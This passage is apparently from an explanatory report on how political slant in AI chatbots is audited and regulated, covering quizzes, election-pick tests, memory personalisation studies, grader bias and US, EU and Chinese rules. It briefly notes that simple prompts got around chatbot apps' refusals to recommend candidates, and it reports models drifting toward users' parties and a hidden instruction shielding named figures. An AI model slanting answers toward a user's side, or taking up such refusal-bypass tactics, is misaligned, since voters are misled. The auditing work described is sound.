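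Presenting it that way would be false balance. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff showed in 2004 how an ordinary professional norm can produce it. Just over half of the articles they sampled on global warming, from leading US newspapers between 1988 and 2002, gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to it and the view that natural causes explained it. Even if every quotation were accurate, readers would come away with the wrong idea of what scientists thought.

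Language models don't seem to give in to this easily on climate change. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested how three models responded to users who sounded sceptical of climate science, and none retreated into false balance. One, a Llama model, used almost three times as much language asserting the consensus. The models' responses barely changed when users sounded worried about the climate. The models therefore kept to the evidence but did not treat all users alike, and a sceptic might reasonably feel lectured.

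### What an auditor has to declare

A bias score means little unless the auditor says which standard applies to each kind of question and who decided which questions are factual. If the standard involves a comparison, readers also need to know what the auditor compared the answers with. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) includes a grading scale on which "balanced" means balanced between a left-wing text and a right-wing text. If the right-wing text denied that humans are warming the climate, an answer halfway between the two could score as balanced and still be wrong. If the standard is median opinion or expert consensus, the auditor needs to give the date, and for median opinion, also the country.

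The auditor should publish the exact questions and say whether the model could answer freely or had to pick an option. Since models adapt to their audience, the auditor should also say what the prompts reveal about the person asking. Finally, the auditor should report which version of the product they tested, including its system prompt and whether it could search the web.

Graders need checking as well. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes two AI graders that disagreed, one of which sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one answer had sidestepped the request. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), researchers gave AI graders an eight-part definition of neutrality, then repeated part of the test without it. About 86% of the ratings stayed the same. Publishing a definition therefore doesn't prove that the graders applied it, though their built-in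 standard of neutrality may have resembled the written one.

Finally, the auditor has to say in advance how large a departure from the standard counts as slant. In Stray and colleagues' study, the five models' default answers had approval gaps of between 0.01 and 0.12. Four of the five models would fail with a limit of 0.05, and all of them would pass with a limit of 0.15.

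## How is slant measured, and what have audits found?

In 2026, one audit of slant rated Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the most balanced of the models it tested, and another ranked it last. The two audits used different kinds of questions and scored the answers differently.

### Questionnaires with fixed answers

The simplest method is to give the model a political quiz written for people. The Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, asks whether people agree that it is foolish to be proud of one's country of birth, since nobody chooses it. Quizzes are cheap and easy to repeat. If people have taken the same quiz, auditors can also place a model on the same scale as voters or politicians. In February and March 2026, Danish researchers gave models including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama the statements from Denmark's candidate questionnaires of 2022 and 2026. The University of Copenhagen's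 *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026) states their conclusion in its title.

But few users ask a chatbot whether it agrees with a slogan. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, warns that making a model choose from fixed answers doesn't reflect typical use. He combined a questionnaire with three other measures, including how closely a model's wording resembled that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress. All four pointed to a left lean in most chatbots of the time.

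Reversing a question can also affect the results. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) tested how far prompts could push a model left or right. They wrote 200 yes-or-no questions in which "yes" always meant more freedom, such as whether the state should stop using taxes to subsidise art. When they rewrote the questions so that "yes" meant less freedom, most models shifted in ways the researchers hadn't expected. The models may have been reacting partly to the format, or to similar questions in their training text.

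A forced choice also hides how strong a preference is. Suppose a model leans very slightly towards one party, and an auditor makes it choose a candidate in each of 100 races. The model may choose that party's candidate nearly every time, just as a model with an overwhelming preference would.

This is a problem for a striking result from the 2026 campaign. In October, Convovo, a design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and governor, and told them to name one candidate in each without hedging. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%.

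Parikh's team had sent the questions through the API. When they put the same question to the ChatGPT and Grok apps, both declined to recommend anyone. OpenAI objected that the test didn't reflect what its users see. Parikh replied that simple prompts could get around the apps' refusals, and that the resulting picks largely matched the earlier ones. Both points can be right, because the API result shows whom the model picks when it is made to choose, and a voter who asks the app only once will get a refusal.

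Parikh then switched off web search for 30 of the races. GPT-6.1 Sol still chose the Democrat in 24, chose the Republican in one and declined to choose in five. Grok declined in 27 and chose the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concludes that GPT's preference comes mostly from the model itself and Grok's from its searches. With search on, Grok looked up immigration, taxes, crime and energy, and a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of its answers. GPT looked up healthcare and abortion more often, and sometimes searched only for the Democrat.

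The conclusion about GPT seems sound, though 30 races is a small sample. The conclusion about Grok is less certain. According to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*, every API request to Grok contained about 1,240 extra tokens (short pieces of text) that the researchers could not see or remove. If these were instructions, they could have affected the searches and the refusals.

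### Voting advice that can be wrong

Some tests of voting advice don't need a definition of neutrality, because the auditor gives the system a voter's opinions and checks whether it recommends the party that matches them. The Dutch data protection authority ran this kind of test before the October 2025 parliamentary election. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters* (Erikson, 2026) reports that popular chatbots recommended two of the 15 parties far too often, Geert Wilders's far-right PVV and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA. Together they got 56% of first recommendations by the authority's count.

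The chatbots were biased against the parties between these two, but an audit that averaged their recommendations on a left–right scale might have missed this, because the two parties are on opposite sides. In a second test, before the municipal elections of March 2026, the chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones. Erikson links this to how little information the chatbots have about local parties, a shortage of documents like the one that left the West Virginia voter with almost nothing on one of his Senate candidates.

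Invented voters also let an auditor change one detail at a time. Miyazaki and Hall sent five models 36,300 requests for party recommendations in a Japanese election, varying the voter's policy views, gender and region. If the recommendation changes with the voter's gender while the policy views stay the same, it isn't based only on policy views. The weakness of this method is that invented voters state their opinions more neatly than real voters, who often don't know what they think until somebody asks.

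Refusals can make these results misleading. In *LLMs as voting advice machines*, Gemini 3 Flash recommended only Democrats, but it did so just 8.3% of the time and refused to recommend a party the other 91.7%. Grok 4.1 Fast refused only 6.7% of the time and split its recommendations almost evenly between the two parties.

### Open answers and the Washington Post test

Another method is to let the model answer in its own words and have someone classify the answer. The best-known example is *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, June 2026), which tested six models for the Washington Post. Schaul reports asking more than two dozen questions, and the number of labelled answers in a later replication implies 30 per model. One question was about *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court case that loosened limits on corporate spending in elections. The models had to answer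 in 30 words or fewer. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both.

The shares in the table come from Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, and the model versions come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The last column is a 95% confidence interval for the left-only share, assuming 30 questions.

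| Model | Left only | Right only | Both | Interval for left only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% | 63–90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% | 52–83% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% | 27–61% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% | 25–58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% | 2–21% |

The sixth model was Arya, from the right-wing social network Gab, which says it built the model on conservative principles. Half of Arya's answers gave only a left-leaning position.

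The intervals are wide because the test has only 30 questions. For GPT-5.5, the standard error is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 30, or about 7 percentage points, and doubling it gives a margin of roughly 14 points either way. (The table uses a version of this calculation that works better for small samples.) Claude gave left-only answers to 13 questions and Grok to 12, a difference too small to show which of them does it more. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is far too large to be due to chance.

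Schaul asked each question five times, and the shares stayed relatively stable. This consistency doesn't narrow the intervals much, because repeating a question about *Citizens United* doesn't show how a model would answer one about the minimum wage. The calculation also treats the 30 questions as a random sample of political questions, although researchers chose them.

The word limit mattered a great deal. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, reports a replication with two of the models. Its author first used the Post's instructions, then removed the word limit, then removed the instructions altogether. Finally, the author dropped "fringe" questions, keeping only those where at least 30% of Democrats took the left-leaning side and at least 30% of Republicans took the right-leaning one.

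| Share of left-only answers | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's instructions | About 80% | 38% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No instructions | 34% | 9% |
| No instructions or fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

Removing some of the fringe questions is reasonable. For example, one asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, which few Republicans want. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for conquest, so part of its excellent score comes from an answer that many people would call false balance.

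But an answer can mention both sides and still favor one. In the essay, AI judges looked for any preference in the answers to the remaining questions and found some preference for the left in 73% of GPT-5.5's and 29% of Claude's. GPT-5.5 therefore appears to lean left, though much less crudely than "80%" suggests. The 30-word test still has some use because it shows which argument a model puts first when it has room for only one. Readers also see answers of about that length, such as a one-sentence summary of the minimum wage debate.

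OpenAI told the Post it couldn't replicate the findings, and Google couldn't reproduce Gemini's few one-sided answers. Anthropic said the test didn't reflect how most people use its products and that Claude normally has more room for context.

### Mirrored requests and the developers' own tests

Anthropic's November 2025 evaluation used mirrored requests. For example, an auditor might ask for one essay on how a $15 minimum wage helps low-paid workers and another on how it hurts them. eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* reports that the evaluation covered six models, including competitors', and that Anthropic released the data so that rivals could check the results. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and Grok 4 (96%), and ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%), GPT-5 (89%) and Llama 4 (66%).

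With this method, the auditor only has to judge whether two pieces of work are equally good, without deciding where the political centre is. But it can miss latent bias. A model can write excellent essays for both sides on request and still lead with job losses whenever someone asks a neutral question. Claude's high score on mirrored requests is therefore compatible with a newer Claude's 43% in the Post's test.

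Anthropic told the Post that it tests for bias before every model launch, and it publishes results in its system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts for *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), five on each of 100 topics, ranging from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. In the neutral prompt on immigration, the user asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. In the strongly conservative one, the user complains of an invasion and asks why the country doesn't use the military.

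A grader model, GPT-5 thinking, scored the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Among the older models, o3 scored worst, at 0.138, and the GPT-5 models did about 30% better than their predecessors. Strongly liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than strongly conservative ones did.

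This evaluation is closer to how people talk to chatbots than a quiz is, and it detects flattery as well as a fixed lean. But the grader was also one of the models being tested. OpenAI left out answers that use web search, so the evaluation doesn't cover the choice of sources. The overall score measures the amount of bias but not its direction, so it can't confirm or refute the Post's finding of a left lean.

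OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses about recipes, spreadsheets and code. If one response in a thousand concerned contested politics, 0.01% of all responses would equal a tenth of the political ones. OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to how rarely users ask politically slanted questions.

### Letting the public score the answers

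In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked 24 models 30 questions and had Americans compare the answers without knowing which model had written them. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people gave 180,126 ratings, and Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. Stanford GSB reports that people saw nearly all the answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. A short instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans, and made users more satisfied.

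The agreement between the parties is hard to dismiss, because Democrats had no obvious reason to call a model biased in their favour. But some of the questions, which the Post later reused, are loaded. One asks, "Should the government decide what classes colleges teach or should academic freedom prevail?" An ordinary defence of academic freedom then counts as left-leaning.

Westwood and his co-authors also caution that users may perceive objective, factual information as slanted. Users can miss real slant, too. A reader who has never heard that a higher minimum wage might reduce poverty won't notice when an answer leaves it out. User ratings are a good measure of opinionated language but a much worse measure of omissions, which are probably the more common form of slant in AI search.

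### Role-play and long conversations

A model that answers a direct question carefully may behave differently in a story. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios. In one, the model's city becomes a sanctuary city (one that limits its cooperation with immigration enforcement), and a friend says "we must protect our neighbors". The model describes its thoughts and feelings, weighs conflicting loyalties, faces a deadline and finally says what it sacrificed.

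The models committed to a stance more firmly in the role-play scenarios (4.5 on a scale from 0 to 5) than when asked direct questions (3.1). Seven of the eight models leaned left, with averages between 25 and 39 on a scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left). Grok averaged −8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that this slight rightward lean could be due to chance.

Pushing a model to name its "non-negotiables" may create some of the commitment that the test then measures. A model can express a commitment convincingly without holding it. The results also became more sensitive to wording as the scenarios went on, so paraphrasing the same story could noticeably change the model's profile.

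Vetto, a company that tests AI models, used conversations of 26 to 30 messages in which another model played the user. A panel of four models judged whether the system stayed neutral. Grok 4.3 passed 72% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 57%, GPT-5.5 34% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30%. Gemini's last place is nearly the opposite of the Post's result. Gemini may start out balanced and then give way to a user who keeps pushing, which a single question would not reveal. The four judges may also have preferred Grok's style.

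### Checking the sources

Source audits examine the links in an answer. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), ISD tested default consumer models from six developers. It asked them 15 ordinary questions for each state about when, where and how to vote, plus five based on disputed claims. It recorded what kinds of sources the models cited and whether their answers got worse in Spanish. When States United asked similar questions, ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in 39.4% of its responses and Google's AI did so in 55.6%.

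These audits are among the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether a link is there. They work well for voting procedures, where everyone agrees which source should come first. On the minimum wage, no official website has the answer, so the auditor has to classify the sources as left or right. Even a balanced list of links can accompany a one-sided answer. When ChatGPT's memory moved its answers towards the user's party, the political lean of the cited sites didn't change.

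Audits that score source selection together with other criteria can produce alarming figures that are hard to interpret. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a test of more than 3,100 questions by the evaluation firm Forum AI. Answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection 90% of the time. Nearly 36% had a factual error, but the 90% figure doesn't show how many were slanted.

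### Tests inside people's own accounts

All these methods test a model that has little or no information about the person asking. Princeton CITP avoided this by testing ChatGPT's memory in 160 users' own accounts just before the November 2026 midterms, asking each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. It repeated the test about a week after the election with 167 people in the same five states.

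ChatGPT's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so asking twice in each setting helps distinguish personalisation from random variation. The invented scores below show how to do this with four answers, using the scale from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

| | Memory on | Memory off | Average gap, same setting | Average gap, different settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
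| User A | −1, +1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| User B | −2, −1 | 0, +1 | 1 | 2 |

User A's answers show no sign of personalisation, because two answers differ by 1 point on average whether they come from the same setting or different ones. An auditor who asked the question only once in each setting might blame memory for that gap. For User B, answers from different settings differ by 1 point more on average than answers from the same setting. User B's answers average +0.5 without memory and −1.5 with it, a move of 2 points towards the Democrats. If User B is a Democrat, that counts as a move towards the user's own side.

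In the real data, the extra gap in the first audit was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, adding about 20% to ChatGPT's ordinary variation between answers. It was largest for local election news, where answers in different settings differed by a point or more 38% of the time, compared with 24% in the same setting. After the election, Princeton CITP found a slightly larger extra gap of 0.16 standard deviations. The move towards the user's own party fell from 0.10 to 0.08 standard deviations and was no longer statistically clear.

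This may understate how much ChatGPT personalises its answers. Even with memory off, models can often access the user's name, approximate location and some usage data, so neither setting gives the answer a stranger would get.

After the election, ChatGPT named a candidate as the better match in 34 of 616 answers to requests for voting advice (5.5%), up from 2 of 576 before it (0.3%). The increase was unrelated to memory, which was on for 17 of the 34 answers and off for the other 17. Most of the candidates it picked were Democrats, which may partly reflect the priorities in the questions, such as the cost of childcare and corporate corruption. A voter who cared most about border security might have been given different candidates.

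The researchers can't say why ChatGPT became more willing to choose, because two things had changed at once. The election was over, and the question was now whom the user *should have* voted for. Asking about a future race in the same week could have separated the two explanations. ChatGPT's sources also changed. The share of its answers to requests for voting advice that cited Democracy Works fell from 78% before the vote to zero a week later. Democracy Works is a nonprofit that compiles official voting information, and OpenAI had built its data into ChatGPT.

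### Why the audits disagree

Audits of Grok have produced very different results. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Andrew Hall writes that Americans rated it the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025, though OpenAI's models held that place in his own project's earlier summary. In the Post's test of June 2026, Grok gave almost as many right-only answers as left-only ones, and in October it picked Republicans in 92% of races. These results could all be accurate, because they concern different versions of Grok and only the October result involved web searches that favoured conservative sources.

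An audit is evidence about one product in one period, because versions go out of date quickly. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (2025) found that models' answers changed over the campaign and varied with what users revealed about themselves. ChatGPT's change of sources in November 2026 took less than two weeks.

Testing through the API also differs from ordinary use because the model runs without ChatGPT's own instructions. Removing the Post's instructions brought the critical essay's test closer to ordinary use, but ChatGPT's were still missing. Tests in the app are more realistic, but they are slow, and auditors can't control changes the company makes during the test. An audit that uses both methods can at least show whether the product's instructions hide a preference or remove it.

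AI models used to judge slant have slants of their own. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, had models classify news articles by political leaning. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and they correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but 2.0% of far-right content. An auditor who used such a model would tend to find a left lean in answers that had none.

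Khetan and Khetan checked for this by giving their three judges a left-wing answer, a right-wing one and a balanced one. The balanced answer scored 15.5 points to the left of zero. If that is the neutral point on their scale, Claude's lean shrinks from 25 points to 9. But this adjustment rests on a single balanced answer, which may have leaned slightly itself.

A judge's slant matters less when the auditor compares two sets of answers. If Princeton's judges placed every answer a point too far towards the Democrats, the error would cancel out in a comparison of answers with memory on and memory off, but it would distort a score for ChatGPT's overall lean. On a set of news questions asked in both audits, the judges gave the average answer a score of −0.93 before the election and −0.92 after it. Both scores are about nine times the size of the personalisation effect, but they are accurate only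 if the judges put zero in the right place.

Despite these problems, most audits of ordinary English-language answers have found some lean to the left. Some of these audits used human raters and others used AI, so the choice of rater can't fully explain the lean. Its size is much less certain, and even the ranking of Gemini and Grok depends on the test.

### From a score to a reader

A slant score describes text and can't be converted into a change in readers' opinions. Memory moved ChatGPT's answers by about 0.1 on the judges' scale, and GPT-4o's history summaries moved readers' views by 0.1 on a separate scale, but the similar numbers don't mean the effects were equally large.

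A higher slant score doesn't necessarily mean a larger effect on readers. A blunt 30-word answer in favour of abolishing the electoral college gets the worst possible mark in the Post's test, but a reader may disagree with it. A long answer that covers both sides but gives better evidence for one would pass, and in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, detailed answers in a measured tone changed beliefs most.

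Researchers could test whether slant scores predict influence by randomly assigning readers answers that auditors have already scored, then comparing their views on the issue before and after reading. If answers with higher scores changed readers' views more, a slant score would be a reasonable warning of influence. If they didn't, auditors would need to measure something else, perhaps which facts an answer leaves out.

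## Who checks these values today?

Newspapers, academics and nonprofits carry out most audits of slant. They can publish their results, but they can't make a company hand over its system prompt or change its answers. Some government bodies can. China requires companies to test their chatbots' political answers before the public can use them. The United States and the European Union have no equivalent test, though several of their authorities have powers that could apply to slanted answers.

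### What the US government buys

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which applies to language models that federal agencies buy. The models must be truthful when someone asks for facts or analysis, and they must be politically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

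The order's examples of ideology all come from the left. They include critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism, as quoted by Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three American digital rights advocacy groups. An official guided by these examples would look harder for left-wing slant than for right-wing slant.

In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies for the president, sent them a memo on applying the order. Agencies must obtain a supplier's acceptable-use policy, technical documentation and user guidance, and users must have a way to report answers that break the rules. Agencies can also ask about system prompts, post-training and the results of bias tests. The memo advises against demanding the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A supplier that breaks the terms can lose the contract and have to pay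 for removing its system.

Agencies can therefore see much more than an outside auditor. But the memo sets no standard test or pass mark, so two agencies could reach different verdicts on the same model. The order also doesn't cover the chatbots the public uses, although it could still affect them if a supplier prefers not to maintain two versions.

### The FTC's theory of hidden steering

The administration turned to consumer protection law for products sold to the public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. For a first offence, the FTC can usually order a company to stop, but can fine it only if the company later breaks the order.

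In December 2025, Executive Order 14365 gave the FTC 90 days to explain when this ban overrides state laws that make companies alter a model's "truthful outputs". The FTC published the resulting *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 1 July, almost four months late.

Since 1984, the FTC has considered a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. According to PPC Land, the FTC argues that AI companies have spent years advertising their systems as tools that aim for the best possible answer, and that people now trust these systems on medicine, money and homework. A company breaks the promise made in that advertising if it deliberately designs its system to pursue another goal without telling users.

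The promise does not have to be explicit. According to the National Law Review (2026), the FTC says deception includes half-truths, implied claims and cases where only a "significant minority" of consumers are misled.

The company's motive doesn't matter either. The FTC's best-known example is a developer who trains a model to correct "historical injustices" in the facts. Steptoe notes that the FTC also mentions public pressure over politically sensitive answers as a motive, and the National Law Review adds avoiding controversial topics and limiting legal risk. On that reading, a company that quietly told its chatbot to avoid questions about abortion could also be deceiving people.

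If a model makes something up because of its technical limits, the FTC doesn't regard that alone as deception. Twenty-one attorneys general, led by the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), warn that this exemption may become harder to justify, because developers may eventually be able to prevent many such errors, and leaving them in would then be a design choice.

A company can also avoid liability by telling users what it is doing, but the FTC requires more than a sentence in the terms of service. A single notice that later disappears into fine print probably won't be enough either. The disclosure has to "dispel the notion that the system is designed to give the best answer", and it must be more prominent and persistent the more the system departs from what people expect.

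The table applies this reasoning to a chatbot that answers a question about a $15 minimum wage. The results are inferences, because the FTC has not brought a case of this kind.

| What happened | Probable result |
|---|---|
| The model invents a figure for job losses | Exempt as an ordinary error |
| The developer secretly trains the model to understate job losses | Deceptive |
| The developer secretly tells the model to lead with job losses, but every figure is correct | Unclear |
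| The training text happened to dwell on living costs, and so does the model | Probably exempt, because nobody chose the slant |
| The developer makes the model favour one side and tells users so prominently | Allowed |

The FTC's theory therefore covers deliberate falsification well, but it doesn't cover most latent bias. The third row is the hardest case because an answer that gives only the Budget Office's estimate of job losses contains nothing inaccurate. The FTC could argue that the company's advertising was a half-truth because it didn't mention the instruction, but it would have to convince a court that users expected more than correct figures.

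The FTC can demand internal documents from AI companies as well as examine their systems' answers. In 2025 it ordered seven chatbot companies to report on their safety practices, and it could use the same power to ask for system prompts and the guidelines given to raters. This power weakens the objection in PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* that the FTC has no test for telling an honest mistake from a deliberate one, since AI systems give different answers to the same question anyway.

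### A rule about promises or a rule about answers?

Critics disagree about how much the FTC has claimed. Moriarty (2026) argues in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the legal position behind the political language is fairly ordinary. On this reading, the FTC would police companies' claims about their models, not the models' output, so a company could make its chatbot as "woke" as it liked, provided it didn't suggest otherwise.

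Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF see a much bigger threat in government censorship. They ask readers to imagine a federal agency telling newspapers that, because they claim to report the truth, they must either drop any hidden ideological aim or print a permanent disclaimer that satisfies the agency. They argue that most Americans would call that censorship, and they see no reason to treat AI companies differently.

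Moriarty is right about the legal test, but the three groups have a point about its effects. The FTC thinks practically every AI company implicitly promises accuracy, so even a company that makes no explicit promises must publish a disclaimer or risk an investigation into whether its training was ideological.

How intrusive that investigation would be depends on the evidence. The FTC could compare xAI's description of Grok as "truth-seeking" with Grok's February 2025 instruction, which shielded Musk and Trump from claims that they spread misinformation, without having to decide whether those claims were true. xAI's statement that an employee acted without approval would complicate the case. If the alleged steering came from thousands of raters' judgements instead, the FTC would have to decide what the model should have said.

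The three groups argue that nobody could make that decision objectively. Accuracy is easy to define for software that reads medical scans, but a language model has no correct overall behaviour to compare it with. It also has no unaltered version to return to, because post-training always involves choices. The groups accept that anyone can still check a single fact. But without such a baseline, the FTC needs a way to distinguish ideological steering from routine safety training, and PPC Land notes that the statement doesn't provide one.

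Another objection is that the FTC has no good evidence of what consumers expect, since it cites no survey. The company slogans it quotes also differ. xAI offers "unfiltered answers", while Anthropic describes Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". The three groups take these differences as a sign that developers compete openly on their values. ICLE, a research centre generally sceptical of regulation, examined what the main AI companies tell their customers and concluded that the FTC may have no viable basis for enforcement.

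Moriarty also cites the 1984 *International Harvester* decision, in which the FTC itself refused to treat a company's silence about a hazard as deception because doing so could expand the idea of deception "virtually without limits". The new theory relies on a similarly broad implied promise. If courts accepted it, it would also apply to chatbots that secretly favour advertisers' products or misuse personal data, so an order meant to reduce regulation of AI would have created a broad new basis for regulating it.

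The constitutional objection is probably the strongest. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as protected speech, and said it was not the government's job to decide the right balance of private expression. The three groups argue that an AI developer makes similar choices. They also point out that the FTC's examples, correcting "historical injustices" and promoting "equity", single out one side's views. A future Commission could use the same theory against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines.

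They also object to the disclaimer, because it would force a company to declare that its values conflict with accuracy. They would prefer a rule requiring companies to publish factual information they already have, such as their system prompts. Such a rule would have exposed the instructions given to Grok, but not a slant that came from training.

The FTC's supporters can reply that doing nothing leaves people subject to company choices they can't see. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from a Washington think tank, treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue because so many people now get information through them. The attorneys general accept part of this argument, agreeing that consumers rely on companies' claims about their models and that the law can hold companies to those claims.

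### The clash with Colorado

The president's order was aimed largely at a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems. The state has since replaced that law with one that takes effect in January 2027, but PPC Land reports that the FTC thinks the new version "poses many of the same concerns". The FTC worries that a developer could distort accurate outputs to avoid liability for results that differ between racial or other groups. Complying with state law would be no defence against a charge of deceiving consumers.

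The attorneys general reply that preventing discrimination doesn't make a model less accurate. Their clearest example is a hiring tool that rejects qualified applicants because they are older. Removing that rule would improve the tool, and employers presumably expect software they can use legally. Their general claim goes too far, because making results more equal can reduce a model's predictive accuracy. But accurately predicting past decisions is of little use if those decisions were discriminatory.

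The FTC's argument that federal law overrides Colorado's has a further weakness. The FTC Act doesn't explicitly override state laws, so the FTC would have to show a real conflict, for instance that a company can't obey both laws. But the FTC says that disclosure prevents deception, so a company could obey both by adjusting its system for Colorado and telling its users. ICLE concludes that state AI laws generally don't make it impossible to comply with the FTC Act.

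This dispute has little to do with AI search. According to Moriarty, Colorado's revised law concerns bias in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and loans. A chatbot that describes the minimum wage isn't making that kind of decision.

The courts may settle part of the conflict. In April 2026 xAI sued to block Colorado's original law, and the US Justice Department joined the case. A judge then barred Colorado from enforcing the law until the state had finished writing its rules and the court had issued a decision. No court has yet decided whether the FTC Act overrides a state law like this one.

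### Still a proposal

Comments on the FTC's draft policy statement closed on 31 July 2026. PYMNTS later reported that the FTC had not finalised the statement or said when it would, and no final version seems to have appeared by the autumn. Even a final version would only explain how the FTC reads existing law and would not create new duties. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) calls policy statements the least binding form of guidance an agency normally gives.

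Companies may still adjust their models to stay out of trouble. The president also now has more control over the FTC. Legal 500's *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission* (2026) reports that on 29 June, two days before the FTC published its proposal, the Supreme Court ruled that the president can dismiss commissioners at will. The FTC's view of what counts as ideology may therefore change with the president.

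Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, had already tried a similar approach in July 2025. He demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on fighting antisemitism, and he suggested that the ranking might break Missouri's consumer protection law. But a ranking of presidents is an opinion, so no fact could prove it wrong.

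### What the EU can examine

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to regulating slant, though it never uses the word. Search engines and platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have to assess every year whether their services could harm elections, public debate or fundamental rights, and reduce any serious risks. They also have to pay for an annual independent audit. The European Commission can demand internal information and fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

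These duties cover Google Search and Microsoft's Bing, including the AI answers built into them. In March 2024 the Commission asked both companies how they were handling risks from generative AI, including false answers and voter manipulation. But the companies write the risk assessments themselves, and the auditors check whether the companies have met their legal duties. Neither the companies nor the auditors have to measure whether answers on the minimum wage favour one side.

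ChatGPT's search function had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold. But the duties apply only once the Commission designates the service, and in early 2026 it was still considering whether to do so.

Since October 2025, the Act has also let approved researchers request internal data from designated services to study risks to the EU. They could, for example, ask Google which political searches produce an AI Overview. Outsiders have so far had to find this out by running thousands of searches. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

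The EU's AI Act has a separate ban on manipulation, in force since February 2025. It applies to AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if they impair the ability to make an informed decision and are likely to cause significant harm. An AI summary that leaves out one side of a wage debate would be unlikely to meet these conditions. The Act might cover a campaign chatbot more easily, because it lists systems intended to influence voting as high-risk.

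Some AI tutors are high-risk too. The category includes systems that decide who gets a school place or evaluate what pupils have learned, even if only to choose their next lesson. A tutor that marks a pupil's essay on the causes of a war and adapts the course accordingly is probably included, but a chatbot that only explains those causes is not. Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to document them, check the data for discriminatory bias and allow for human oversight. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027, and suppliers of educational systems will mostly assess their own compliance.

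The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks". A code of practice published in July 2025, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, lists harmful manipulation as one of these risks, meaning the use of AI to distort beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026, and can demand documents and test models itself. The persuasion experiments would be relevant to a systemic risk assessment, but a mild, unintended lean in ordinary answers probably wouldn't be.

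### China's compulsory test

China has the clearest example of a compulsory values audit. A company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, before it can offer the public a chatbot capable of influencing public opinion.

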